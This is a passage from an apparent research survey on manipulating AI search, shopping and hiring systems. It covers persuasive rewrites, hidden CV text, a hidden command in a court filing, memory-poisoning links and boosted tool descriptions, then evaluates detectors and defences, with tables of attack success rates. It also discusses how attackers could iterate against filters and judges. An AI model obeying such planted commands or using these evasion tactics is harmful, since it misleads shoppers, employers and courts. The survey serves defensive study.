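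The buyer's test is closest to the definition of manipulation as gaining rank by something other than true and relevant information. It is awkward to apply to the second edit, which moves the wattage to the start of the listing. If the model reads the whole listing either way, the move gives it no new information, so any gain comes from position alone and strictly counts as manipulation. If the system reads only the start of each listing, the move may be the only way to get the wattage to the model. The seller usually can't tell which is the case, and few people would call it dishonest to put the most useful fact first. Because the definition covers only how a candidate gained rank, meeting it doesn't show that the candidate's owner did anything wrong.

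### Ordinary marketing or an attack?

People who develop optimisation methods see the first three edits as a service to readers. Sourirajan and colleagues write that their method helps good, relevant material get seen, and they warn that others could misuse it to fabricate citations. Their position is reasonable, but they only instruct the model not to invent facts, and some CHASE rewrites contained invented content despite a similar instruction.

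Li and colleagues take a stricter view and call any malicious use of GEO an attack, even if the new text contains no false statements or commands. They write that optimisation and manipulation "differ in intent rather than mechanism". In their experiments, an attack succeeds when the answer uses the rewritten page as a source, but a company that truthfully tidied its page and then got cited would meet the same test. They acknowledge that the features these rewrites amplify, such as statistics and citations, are also typical of good pages.

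Intent may be the right basis for blame, but a platform can judge only the text, and two companies could publish the same words for different reasons.

Li and colleagues credit the remark about intent to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, but that review's own discussion of the boundary relies on the limits a writer accepts. It proposes four tests, and an edit has to pass all of them:

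- The facts and their qualifications stay true.
- Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The page informs people and gives the model no hidden commands.
- The page discloses its commercial purpose and doesn't invent faults in competitors.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*. They say that honest and malicious optimisers both want visibility, but only the honest ones keep to what is true and verifiable. If a company truthfully restyles the text on its own site, the result would generally pass these tests, but Li and colleagues would count the same text as an attack if the motive was bad.

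The disclosure requirement addresses confusion about who is speaking, a problem the blender example leaves out. Every word in a planted ranking of blenders could be true, and it would still mislead a shopper who took it for an independent review. Wen and colleagues argue that companies that hide their commercial motives can outperform those that advertise openly, and that this pushes the others to hide theirs too.

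They want AI search products to label answers that rest on paid material. They acknowledge that such labels will sometimes be wrong and may make people distrust accurate content, so they propose adding one only when there is an unambiguous sign, such as a link that the page marks as sponsored. This would reduce the number of wrong labels, but the remaining ones would mostly apply to companies that had already disclosed the payment, because an agency that disguises its articles as independent rankings has no reason to mark its links.

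### Applicants and employers

Job applicants, unlike sellers, can argue that employers automated first. If no person will look at a CV until it has passed a model's screening, the applicant may feel entitled to write for the model. The argument is most convincing for someone who has a required skill but calls it by a different name, and so would be rejected by crude keyword matching.

But that person could add the employer's term in ordinary black text, so the argument isn't a reason to hide it. It also leaves out the other applicants, who didn't choose the software and lose places to whoever manipulates it.

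Many employers treat hidden text as dishonest whatever it contains. *AI Prompt Injections*, advice to employers from the law firm Mintz, calls it manipulation and recommends tools that reveal it. But the firm concedes part of the applicants' complaint when it tells employers not to let AI make hiring decisions on its own and calls human review the most important safeguard.

Mintz describes the hidden material in most of these CVs as fabricated skills and fictitious work history, but the hireEZ study behind that description didn't check whether the skills were real. An applicant who lists a real skill in hidden text has concealed something but hasn't lied about being able to do the job.

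### Search companies' rules

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems. Since 15 May 2026, the definition has included attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. According to PPC Land, the update added no new rules and only clarified that the existing ones also cover AI answers. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

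Google judges hidden text by its purpose. It forbids text that a site hides solely to manipulate search engines, but it allows tabs that open when a visitor clicks, notes that appear under the cursor, and text that only screen readers can access. A ban on all hidden text would also remove descriptions that blind shoppers need.

Other Google rules apply to planted articles. Google forbids producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, and it accepts paid links only if the site marks them as paid. It also has a rule against publishing third-party material on a well-ranked site mainly to exploit that site's standing. If pages break this last rule, Google may penalise them for users outside the European Economic Area, while for users inside it, Google may instead separate the pages from the main site and rank them on their own merits.

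Microsoft's Bing named prompt injection earlier. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) quotes a rule from July 2024 under which Bing could demote or delist a site that tried it. Search Engine Journal reports that Bing expanded this rule into a full section when it rewrote the guidelines in February 2026. In the new guidelines, Bing also accepts GEO by name and recommends the second edit by advising site owners to state facts directly, keep each page to one topic and put essential information near the top.

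The third edit is harder to classify. The rewritten guidelines extend the old ban on keyword stuffing to "artificially engineered language" meant to trigger citations or AI responses. But a site owner who follows Bing's advice about direct statements is also writing to get cited, and the recommended and banned writing seem to differ only in degree.

A command can also be in a link instead of on the page. Microsoft has found many real attempts at what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, in which a link opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Wen and colleagues mention "Summarize with AI" links of this kind, which steer the assistant towards recommending particular companies. The visitor expects a summary, but the prompt can also be written to add a lasting recommendation to the assistant's memory.

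### Rules for tools and products

The rules for AI tools are stricter about promotion, perhaps because the model reads the descriptions as part of its instructions. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* cover the directory for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, where a plugin can include MCP tools. They forbid any text that manipulates how the model chooses among plugins. Descriptions may not compare a plugin with others or make unverifiable claims, and developers should avoid tool names such as "best" or "pick_me".

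These rules would exclude most of the additions that worked for Faghih and colleagues. A claim to be the most effective tool is hard to verify, and a request to call the tool whenever possible is too broad. A claim that OpenAI trusts the tool implies an endorsement, which the guidelines also forbid. A claim that the tool is actively maintained could stay if true, and active maintenance is a sensible reason to prefer one of two otherwise identical tools.

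Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions, interfere with calls to other tools or promote products. Its Software Directory Policy also requires descriptions to match precisely what the tool does. By default, however, a submitted server is listed in the directory after an automatic scan. Reviewers test each tool only on servers that Anthropic selects for a higher label. A scan can find a command in a description, but it may not reveal that a tool does less than described.

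These rules also apply only to each company's own directory, and a developer can offer a server to users directly.

An October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Validation guidelines for Copilot agents* requires developers to remove instructional phrases and hidden characters from their descriptions, but lists removing marketing language as only "good-to-fix".

For ordinary products, sellers risk losing their accounts under Amazon's *Product detail page rules*, as of March 2025, if they write purposefully inaccurate or deceptive listings to get around Amazon's restrictions on categories, products and listings. A false claim that a blender is quiet doesn't obviously fall under this rule.

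Google and Amazon also have a financial interest in the competition they judge, because both sell advertising. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* warns that an overly strict filter against promotion could penalise small publishers for honestly describing what they sell, while a lax one would favour whoever can publish the most.

### Consumer and employment law

China has gone furthest in applying its law to GEO. Its Advertising Law requires advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements, and according to Tang and colleagues, a 2024 enforcement guide applies this rule to unlabelled online content that promotes goods. After the March 2026 broadcast about planted recommendations, China's internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI. One of its bulletins named malicious GEO marketing as a form of AI data poisoning. Tang and colleagues note that the authorities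 have acted against individual vendors and articles but left the larger networks mostly unexamined.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires clear labels on paid advertisements. Wen and colleagues want policymakers to extend such rules to AI answers and to make clear that undisclosed commercial influence in those answers can be deceptive.

Consumer law also forbids misleading claims in general, and a false noise level that an assistant repeats to a shopper fits that description well. A hidden command fits less well, because it contains no claim and the shopper never reads it. American courts tolerate vague boasts like "the best blender ever" because they assume that no reasonable buyer relies on them. Language models do seem to rely on them, so a boast that is harmless in a magazine could decide which product an assistant recommends.

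Mintz cites no statute that a job applicant would break by hiding text in a CV, though an employer hardly needs one to reject the applicant.

### White text in a court filing

The best-documented American ruling on a hidden command concerns a court filing. On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself against New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut's Superior Court, filed a motion containing tiny white text that told any AI model reading the document to agree with it and help reverse an earlier decision by the court's clerk. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes the ruling at length. Ifrah Law says this is apparently the first confirmed prompt injection aimed at an American court.

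The text had no chance of working. 404 Media reports that a person at the court noticed it and that the court doesn't use AI to process filings. Judge Walter Spader did use AI while writing his decision, to translate a foreign ruling and check his legal authorities, but he said the judgment remained his own. He also welcomed litigants' honest use of such tools.

Elliott said he had been auditing the court. Some of its orders consisted only of the word "DENIED", and he wanted to know whether anyone had read his filings. But he could have used a neutral instruction, as could the authors who called their hidden prompts a trap. He also kept hiding messages after the court challenged him, which he said was a joke.

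Spader compared the hidden instructions to an improper private communication with the judge, according to Thomson Reuters. In his decision, which Alston & Bird date to 6 August 2026, he relied on the court's inherent authority and on the rule that everyone who files a document certifies that they do so in good faith, so he needed no special law on AI. He didn't fine Elliott, but he took away Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott now has to bring his papers to the clerk's office in person. A Brazilian court had already fined two lawyers who hid a similar command in a petition.

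The ruling punishes the attempt whether or not a machine read the text, as ICML does with authors. But the ruling rests on a duty that people owe to a court, and a blender company owes no such duty to a shopping assistant unless the shop's terms require it.

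## Can manipulated descriptions be detected?

A rule against hidden commands or unsupported boasts has little effect if the platform can't find them. Hidden text is easier to detect, because software can compare what a document displays with what it contains. That comparison doesn't reveal a rewrite in visible text, so a detector has to assess the writing itself.

### Comparing the page with the text behind it

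Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for their study of CVs, and hireEZ now uses both. The Hybrid Cascade Detector first runs ordinary code that examines each piece of text in the PDF, looking for type smaller than four points, letters almost the same colour as their background, areas where the pixels barely vary, and text that leaves almost no ink on the page. A language model then classifies only the suspicious passages, which come from about 2% of CVs, as either attempts to manipulate the screening or accidents of formatting.

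The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer turns each page into an image, extracts the text separately, and gives both to a model that can read images. The model lists any extracted text that it can't find in the image and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. The analyzer doesn't use the cascade's rules, so it could catch hiding tricks that they don't cover, but it is much slower and more expensive. With GPT-5 as the model in both detectors, the analyzer took about 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per CV, while the cascade took 1.35 seconds and cost 0.01 cents.

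Both detectors processed 62,029 CVs, and the researchers checked samples of the results by hand.

| Which detector flagged the CV | CVs | Checked by hand | Real cases among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Analyzer only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These samples imply a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 86.1% for the cascade and 92.7% for the analyzer. The analyzer's false alarms came mostly from the model mislabeling visible text as hidden, especially in long documents. The cascade found about 94% of the cases that at least one detector caught, compared with 77% for the analyzer, but the number of cases both missed is unknown.

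*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a free tool that makes a similar comparison using optical character recognition, software that reads letters from an image. The tool searches a document's extracted text for phrases that resemble commands to a language model, then checks whether each phrase appears in the matching area of the page image. If it doesn't, a person can't see it either. The tool caught the command in all 26 test documents, which covered nine ways of hiding text. In an evaluation on 3,402 documents, its false-positive rate was about one in 1,100. But a hidden list of skills, the most common kind of hidden text in CVs, would probably go undetected because it doesn't resemble a command.

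A mismatch between the page and the stored text can also have a harmless cause. Scientific papers often contain fonts with no table showing which character each shape stands for, so extraction software has to guess. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) reports that such fonts triggered many warnings in benign academic PDFs. The researchers inspected 30 of the high-confidence font warnings and found no attacks. But warnings about hidden injections were rare in benign documents.

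### Detectors that read only the text

General-purpose injection detectors usually receive the extracted text without its colour, size or position. Zhang and colleagues tested three of these detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard is a classifier trained on examples of attacks, DataSentinel is a model tuned to react strongly to injected instructions, and PromptArmor uses a capable model to check whether the text contains an injection.

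| Detector | Share of the 100 CVs it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7% | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5% | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87% | 0.9% |

DataSentinel's 87% is not evidence that it can detect manipulation, because it flagged honest CVs at least as often as manipulated ones. The other two detectors look for commands, and most hidden text in CVs contains none. If these 100 CVs had the usual mix, only about ten contained a command, so even a perfect command detector would have caught about 10%. The test also can't show how many manipulated CVs the hireEZ detectors miss, because the researchers chose the 100 CVs from those that both had flagged.

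Text-only detectors can miss commands too. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs and hid an instruction in a third of them. PromptGuard, a text-only detector, caught 25% of the manipulated files in the test set. A detector that combined the extracted text with information about fonts, colours and positions missed only 2 of 973 manipulated files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 honest ones (4%).

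That detector did much worse on some hiding methods that the researchers had kept out of its training. When the instruction was hidden as an acrostic, the detector scored the manipulated file higher than its unmanipulated counterpart in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

### Why fluent rewriting passes a perplexity filter

If a blender company puts its whole pitch in plain sight, the page and the extracted text agree. One common filter for visible text measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

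exp[ −(1/n) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it) ].

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers proposed filtering text by perplexity to catch the jumbled strings that gradient methods produce, and it does that fairly well. In tests by Nimase and colleagues, a strategic text sequence multiplied a description's perplexity by about nine, and a StealthRank text by 4.3.

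Persuasive edits lowered perplexity instead. Tree search reduced it to 77% of the original, and the rewrite that combined all the styles reduced it to 43%. Chatbots tend to write predictable prose, so a filter that flags surprising text is less likely to flag their rewrites than the honest originals.

Even gradient methods have become harder to detect by perplexity. Tang and colleagues report an average perplexity of 76 for StealthRank's texts, compared with 2,449 for strategic text sequences on the same catalogues. For coffee machines, Xing and colleagues later reported a perplexity of 11 for RAF's texts, compared with 50 for StealthRank's.

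Li and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter in their tests on 2026 models. It removed web pages whose perplexity was outside the normal range, but the attacks' average success rate fell only from 50.3% to 50.0%.

### Word lists and model judges

Nimase and colleagues also tested a filter based on a list of 24 words and 54 phrases typical of promotion, such as "best" and "top choice", which flagged 6% of the honest descriptions. Their other filter used the language model Qwen2.5-14B to judge whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system instead of informing a buyer. They set its threshold so that it also flagged 6% of honest descriptions.

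The table shows how much of each method's average gain on Llama-3.1-8B remained after filtering. A flagged edit counts as a gain of zero, as if the shop had restored the original text. In the last column, the shop uses both filters and accepts a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Method | Gain with no filter | Edits the judge flagged | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after the word list | Gain left after both |
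|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| RAF | 0.026 | 55% | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.003 |
| Added statistics | 0.090 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| All styles combined | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Summary for language models | 0.079 | 18% | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
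| Tree search, written by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, written by Qwen2.5-14B | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |

The judge eliminated the gains of the gradient methods but hardly affected the authoritative rewrites. The two filters also caught different kinds of descriptions. The word list flagged 74% of the combined rewrites, which are full of superlatives, but only 19% of those with added statistics. With both filters in use, every style of rewriting gained less than 0.05, though tree search could still keep nearly half of its gain.

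The last two rows differ only in which model wrote the text. The judge flagged 60% of the texts by Llama but 22% of those by Qwen2.5-14B, the same model as the judge. A judge may be less likely to flag text that resembles its own writing, or Qwen may have produced subtler texts. The study didn't test either explanation.

A threshold that works in one shop may fail in another. The researchers set the judge to flag 5% of honest texts on four of their datasets, then applied it to the fifth. In the worst case, it flagged 43% of honest descriptions. The word list was also inconsistent, flagging none of the honest descriptions in two product datasets but 20% of the documents from C-SEO Bench, where web pages and news articles use words like "first" and "leading" for ordinary reasons.

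Newer judges also miss most texts that people have optimised by hand. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 whether someone had optimised a text for AI search. Both caught 98.7% of the texts with blatant attempts to manipulate a ranking, but Gemini caught only 3.7% of the hand-edited texts and Claude 7.4%.

Detectors of AI-written text aren't a good way to detect manipulation. Pangram, a commercial detector, did well overall in the same test, but its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 81% of honest texts written by AI and only about 4% of honest texts that started with a human writer. A shop that relied on it would mostly penalize sellers for using a chatbot.

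Chu and colleagues reduced this problem by training a classifier on pairs of texts. It had to give a text a higher score after someone optimised it, and about the same score after a chatbot only corrected the grammar. Accuracy on the group of texts it handled worst rose from 72.5% to 88.3%, but its false-positive rates on AI-written and human-written texts still differed by 11 percentage points.

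### Looking for an argument

In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ask their judge, GPT-4o-mini, narrower questions. It scores each description from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader step by step to a verdict. The instructions include examples of ordinary uses that should score low, such as a single safety certificate or a plain star rating.

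The total score is the larger of a weighted average of the five scores and

0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65),

where m is the highest of the five and the formula applies only if m is at least 0.65. The system flags a description at 0.55. Since the judge scores in steps of 0.1, a single device at 0.8 is nearly always what decides, because it gives 0.59 while a device at 0.7 gives only 0.53. The platform can therefore tell a seller which device caused the flag. Two additional checks look for improbable strings and for text stuffed with relevant terms.

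The main test of SCI-Defense used 1,152 attacks in which a model wrote a pitch, tried it on a ranking model and revised it up to five times. Half were step-by-step arguments for choosing the product, and half were invented customer reviews. SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It caught 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved their product into the top three.

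These attacks were unusually easy to spot, however. Their median length was 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for honest texts, and a filter that checked only length caught 80% to 87% of them at about the same false-positive rate. The judge could still largely separate attacks from honest texts of equal length, so it wasn't relying on length alone. But when the researchers shortened the attacks to the length of honest texts, few of those that still reached the top three scored high enough to be flagged.

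Detection was also much weaker for informational web pages, where an argument sounds less like a sales pitch. On pages about subjects such as health and law, the system caught 50% of the arguments and 77% of the reviews, compared with 97.5% and 100% for Amazon products.

Yu and colleagues report that the system caught 70% of rewrites with invented quotations, but only 13% of those with added references, 2.7% of those with added statistics and 2.1% of those in an authoritative tone. It also flagged 1.7% of harmless style changes, so it barely distinguished these from added statistics or an authoritative tone. It flagged less than 1% of texts that claimed the product suited every imaginable user. The judge used by Nimase and colleagues also missed the authoritative tone, but it caught 74% of added statistics, although with a higher false-positive rate, so detection depends heavily on what a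 judge is told to look for.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that a shop has 10,000 descriptions and that sellers have manipulated 1% of them. A filter catches 60% of the manipulated ones and wrongly flags 6% of the honest ones. It then flags 60 of the 100 manipulated descriptions and 594 of the 9,900 honest ones, so the share of flagged descriptions that are guilty is

60 / (60 + 594) ≈ 9%.

These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured all three in the same market. The 1% is close to the rate of hidden text in CVs, and the 60% and 6% match the judge's results on the Llama-written tree search. A shop with numbers like these that automatically removed every flagged listing would remove about ten honest listings for each manipulated one and miss 40 of the 100 manipulated listings.

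The false-positive rate matters most when manipulation is rare. With SCI-Defense's average results on its main test, about 44% of flags would be correct at the same 1% manipulation rate. For the hireEZ cascade, 86% of flags were correct because it wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of honest CVs. Flags are also more reliable when manipulation is more common. If sellers had manipulated 30% of the descriptions, 81% of the first filter's flags would be correct.

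A flag on visible text is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of manipulation. The shop could ask the seller for evidence or have a person read the listing, although that person would have to read 654 listings to find 60 manipulated ones. ICML could reject papers based on its trap for AI-written reviews only because a false match was so unlikely.

The same problem affects estimates of how common manipulation is. Chu and colleagues ran their improved classifier on 10,095 web pages from Google Search and Gemini results and flagged 8.9%. It flagged none of the 613 Wikipedia pages and 11 of the 54 Amazon pages, which is plausible, but nobody knows which pages their owners had optimised. If many of the honest pages were AI-written, false alarms could account for much of the 8.9%.

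### When attackers can adapt

Most of these tests used attacks that someone had written before the detector existed, or without access to it. Real attackers may be able to see whether a text gets through and try again. Suppose that a filter stops 60% of edits, and that each new version has a separate 40% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

Versions of the same text aren't really independent, so the true figure could be lower. A seller also needs some sign of what happened, such as a warning or a sudden drop in rank. Without such a sign, the seller could practise on a similar model.

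Changing a description to pass the filter may make it less persuasive. The shortened attacks against SCI-Defense reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, compared with 51% for the full versions. A detector can therefore be useful even if attackers evade it, provided they lose most of their gain by doing so. To measure this, researchers would have to let an attacker optimise against the detector and the selector together, then see how much gain remains. Nimase and colleagues warn that their detection rates may be optimistic because no attacker optimised against their judge, and Yu and colleagues leave a full test of this kind to future work.

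A judge is a language model that reads text written by the candidate, so an attacker could write text aimed at the judge. Hidden-text detection has the same weakness, since both hireEZ detectors pass the suspicious words to a model. Applicants don't seem to use optimised attacks yet, so the precision figures for both detectors probably describe current CVs well. But applicants would have more reason to adapt if most employers used such detectors.

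A test can overstate a detector's accuracy even when attackers don't adapt to the detector. In the *CrackedPDFs* experiments, a simple classifier based on word frequencies got a perfect score. Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that it relied partly on marker words that their software had placed around every hidden message. A real attacker would have no reason to include those words.

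## Can the selection process be built so that manipulation stops paying?

A filter for manipulative descriptions will sometimes be wrong. A shop can also try to make manipulation unprofitable without identifying every case. It can use a model that resists commands in listings, change the text before the model reads it, change the ranking, reward edits that help shoppers, or rely on evidence that sellers didn't write.

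### Training models to rank instructions

Developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy when instructions conflict. The operator's instructions come first, then the user's, then any in text from web pages, documents and tools. In training, an operator might ask a model to rank ten blenders by quality when one listing contains a command to put a particular blender first. The model is rewarded for ranking the blenders by quality and treating the command as part of the listing. Because the model still receives everything as one stream of text, training makes it less likely to obey a planted command but can't guarantee that it won't.

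Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat describes the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

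Later models did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of those in outside content, where a seller's command would be. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same kind of gap for an earlier model.

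The results depend on the test. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best score up to then on Gray Swan's test. Yet Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes outside researchers who read the same card as showing weaker resistance to injection. Both can be right, because the card also placed Mythos 5 between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety. In November 2026, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider. (PromptArmor here is a security company, not the detector of the same name.)

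These are mostly tests of agents at work, where one success can mean stolen data. A blender company has less to gain from a command that rarely works. Suppose that the shopping assistant obeys the command in 2.87% of requests, the share implied by GPT-6 Sol's score, and otherwise gives the blender its usual 10% chance. Its total chance is

0.0287 + 0.9713 × 0.10 ≈ 12.6%.

That gain of 2.6 points is less than the cost of editing in the earlier example, which was equivalent to 5 points. But a company that can test many commands may find one that works far more often than average, as the results for repeated attempts on Opus 4.6 suggest.

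The hierarchy doesn't help when a listing contains only claims. The operator has asked the model to judge the blenders by their descriptions, so a model that believes an unsupported claim that one blender is the quietest is still following instructions. When Caville and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, claims worked far better than commands. Better training against commands may therefore lead sellers to make more claims.

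### Changing what the model reads

A shop can have a language model paraphrase every listing before the selector sees it. Sneh and colleagues tested this against ToolTweak, their method for rewriting tool names and descriptions until agents pick a tool more often. They had each agent's own model rewrite the tool descriptions in an objective style, then let the attacker run its search again with the paraphrasing in place. The table shows how often the agent picked the promoted tool from a set of five.

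| Agent | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, paraphrased | ToolTweak adapted to paraphrasing | Fixed boast | Fixed boast, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 82% | 49% | 60% | 69% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 63% | 68% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51% | 33% | 45% | 89% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49% | 30% | 38% | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 34% | 47% | 61% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 27% | 34% | 38% | 20% |

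Without manipulation, each tool would be chosen about 20% of the time. Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the boast's advantage on Grok, Gemini and Llama. It was less effective against ToolTweak, which lost just over half of its gain on DeepSeek and less than a fifth on GPT-OSS-20B. Once the attacker adapted, paraphrasing no longer reduced the attack's success on Qwen or Llama.

This is probably because a faithful paraphrase keeps the description's claims. It can turn "the best weather tool" into "a weather tool", but ToolTweak's writing model had instructions to put its bias into factual statements, which an accurate paraphrase has to repeat. The defence also left the tools' names unchanged, although names alone can affect the choice.

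All five tools in each test could do the job, so the experiment doesn't show whether paraphrasing also hides a real advantage. A paraphrase that drops a blender's wattage along with its adjectives would harm the shopper. The paraphrasing model also reads the seller's text, so it needs its own protection against commands in that text.

Fixed fields avoid some of these problems. The shop could ask for a blender's power in watts, its noise in decibels and the length of its warranty, and have the selector rank the blenders using those entries. A field that accepts only a number can't hold a command or a superlative. The platform in the ToolTweak experiments already fixed each tool's list of inputs, but Sneh and colleagues didn't test fixing the descriptions as well.

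A seller can still enter a false number in a field. Fields also leave out any advantage the shop didn't think of, and they encourage sellers to improve the numbers on the form at the expense of everything else. They suit blenders better than research papers, whose value usually lies in an argument that no form can capture. An employer can use them for questions such as whether an applicant has a particular licence, but an applicant with unusual experience may need free text to explain why it is relevant.

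To deal with hidden text, the operator can give the selector only what a person would see, either as an image of each page or as the words that software reads from that image. White text then never reaches the model, and nobody has to decide whether it was a trick or a formatting accident. This works whether the hidden text is a command, a list of skills or an invented job.

Reading images does not remove boasts written in visible text. It is also slower than extracting text and can introduce errors in small print or complicated layouts. It discards text intended for screen readers, and would disable traps like those that ICML hid in papers to catch AI-written reviews.

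### A ranking that prefers the original

An operator can reduce how much a page gains from optimised text without changing the text itself. GEO Defender, published by Li and colleagues in September 2026, does this with a reranker and a set of written rules. The reranker is a small model that chooses which pages are passed to the answering model, and the rules help the answering model decide which of those pages to use.

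The reranker starts as an ordinary open model that scores pages for relevance. Li and colleagues keep its weights fixed and train a small set of additional weights on 36 examples, made from twelve queries and three automated rewriting methods. Each example contains an original page, its optimised version and another relevant, unoptimised page. The reranker is trained to rank both unoptimised pages above the optimised one.

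The training measures how far the reranker's view of a page d has moved from the original model's:

r(d) = log[P_new(d) / P_old(d)],

where P is the page's share of the ranking probability among the candidates. For each pair, the training minimises

−log σ(β × [r(unoptimised page) − r(optimised page)]).

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the new weights promote the unoptimised page relative to the optimised one. A further term penalises the reranker for adjusting the two unoptimised pages by different amounts, so that it mostly keeps the original model's relevance ranking of the two.

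Another model writes the rules by comparing answers that avoided the optimised page with answers that relied on it or rejected good pages. The rules describe warning signs, signs that a page is probably fine, and when to use a doubtful page only as a fallback. Li and colleagues revise the rules over several batches, then add the final version to every prompt. The answering model's weights don't change, so an operator can use the method with a closed model. Rules developed with one model also worked on the other four.

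In tests on 616 cases with five models from 2026, the defence reduced the average share of answers that cited the optimised page from 50.32% to 6.20%. It also worked against the four of the seven rewriting methods that were not used in training, though less consistently against two of them. A fixed warning about manipulative sources reduced the average only to 46.98%.

Li and colleagues also report that the answers kept 94.12% of honest evidence with the defence, compared with 87.80% without one. This figure is the number of citations to unoptimised pages as a percentage of the number in answers written before anyone had optimised a page. It does not show whether the same evidence survived, and it exceeded 100% for two models.

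The results for GPT-5.5 show what each part contributes.

| Defence on GPT-5.5 | Answers citing the optimised page | Citations to other pages, compared with clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45% | 89.66% |
| Fixed warning | 36.36% | 71.67% |
| Reranker only | 10.06% | 98.79% |
| Written rules only | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| Both parts | 5.03% | 86.68% |

The reranker alone removed most of the attacks and kept nearly all the other citations. Adding the rules halved the remaining attacks but also reduced the share of honest evidence kept by about 12 points. An operator who cares about small publishers might reasonably use only the reranker.

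The drop from 50.32% to 6.20% is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues don't say how often the models would have cited the same pages without the edits. The ordinary reranker shortlisted the optimised page in 345 of 616 cases, or 56%, but it had to pick five pages out of ten, so a typical page would be shortlisted 50% of the time. Many of the attacks counted as successful may therefore have been ordinary citations of relevant pages.

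This also means that GEO Defender probably does more than cancel the benefit of editing. An edited page cited in 6% of answers is likely cited much less often than if its owner had left it alone. That removes the reason to manipulate, but the rewrites in these tests were supposed to keep the facts unchanged, so a company that used a chatbot to tidy an accurate page could suffer the same penalty.

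The reranker may have learned to recognise a chatbot's style, because a program wrote every optimised page in its training examples, while the other pages came from the web. Unlike Chu and colleagues' detector, it had no training examples in which a chatbot had only corrected the grammar. Li and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence and keeps rewriting until a page gets through.

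The effect on answer quality was small on average. GPT-5.5 compared each defended answer with one written from the unedited pages, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average difference was −0.01, but about a quarter of the defended answers were worse and about a quarter were better.

### Rewarding edits that help the shopper

Sellers respond to whatever ranking rule they face, so the operator has to predict their response when choosing the rule. The study of this problem is called strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters about people who change their features after seeing how a classifier works.

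Suppose a shop lists every blender that scores at least 70 out of 100, a listing is worth $100 to the seller, and each point gained by editing the description costs $10. Sellers will pay for up to ten points, so every blender that deserves 60 or more gets in. If the shop expects this and raises the threshold to 80, only sellers whose blenders deserve 70 or more will pay to reach it. The shop gets the list it wanted, but a seller whose blender deserves 70 has to spend the full $100, and a blender that deserves 75 is left out if its seller refuses to edit.

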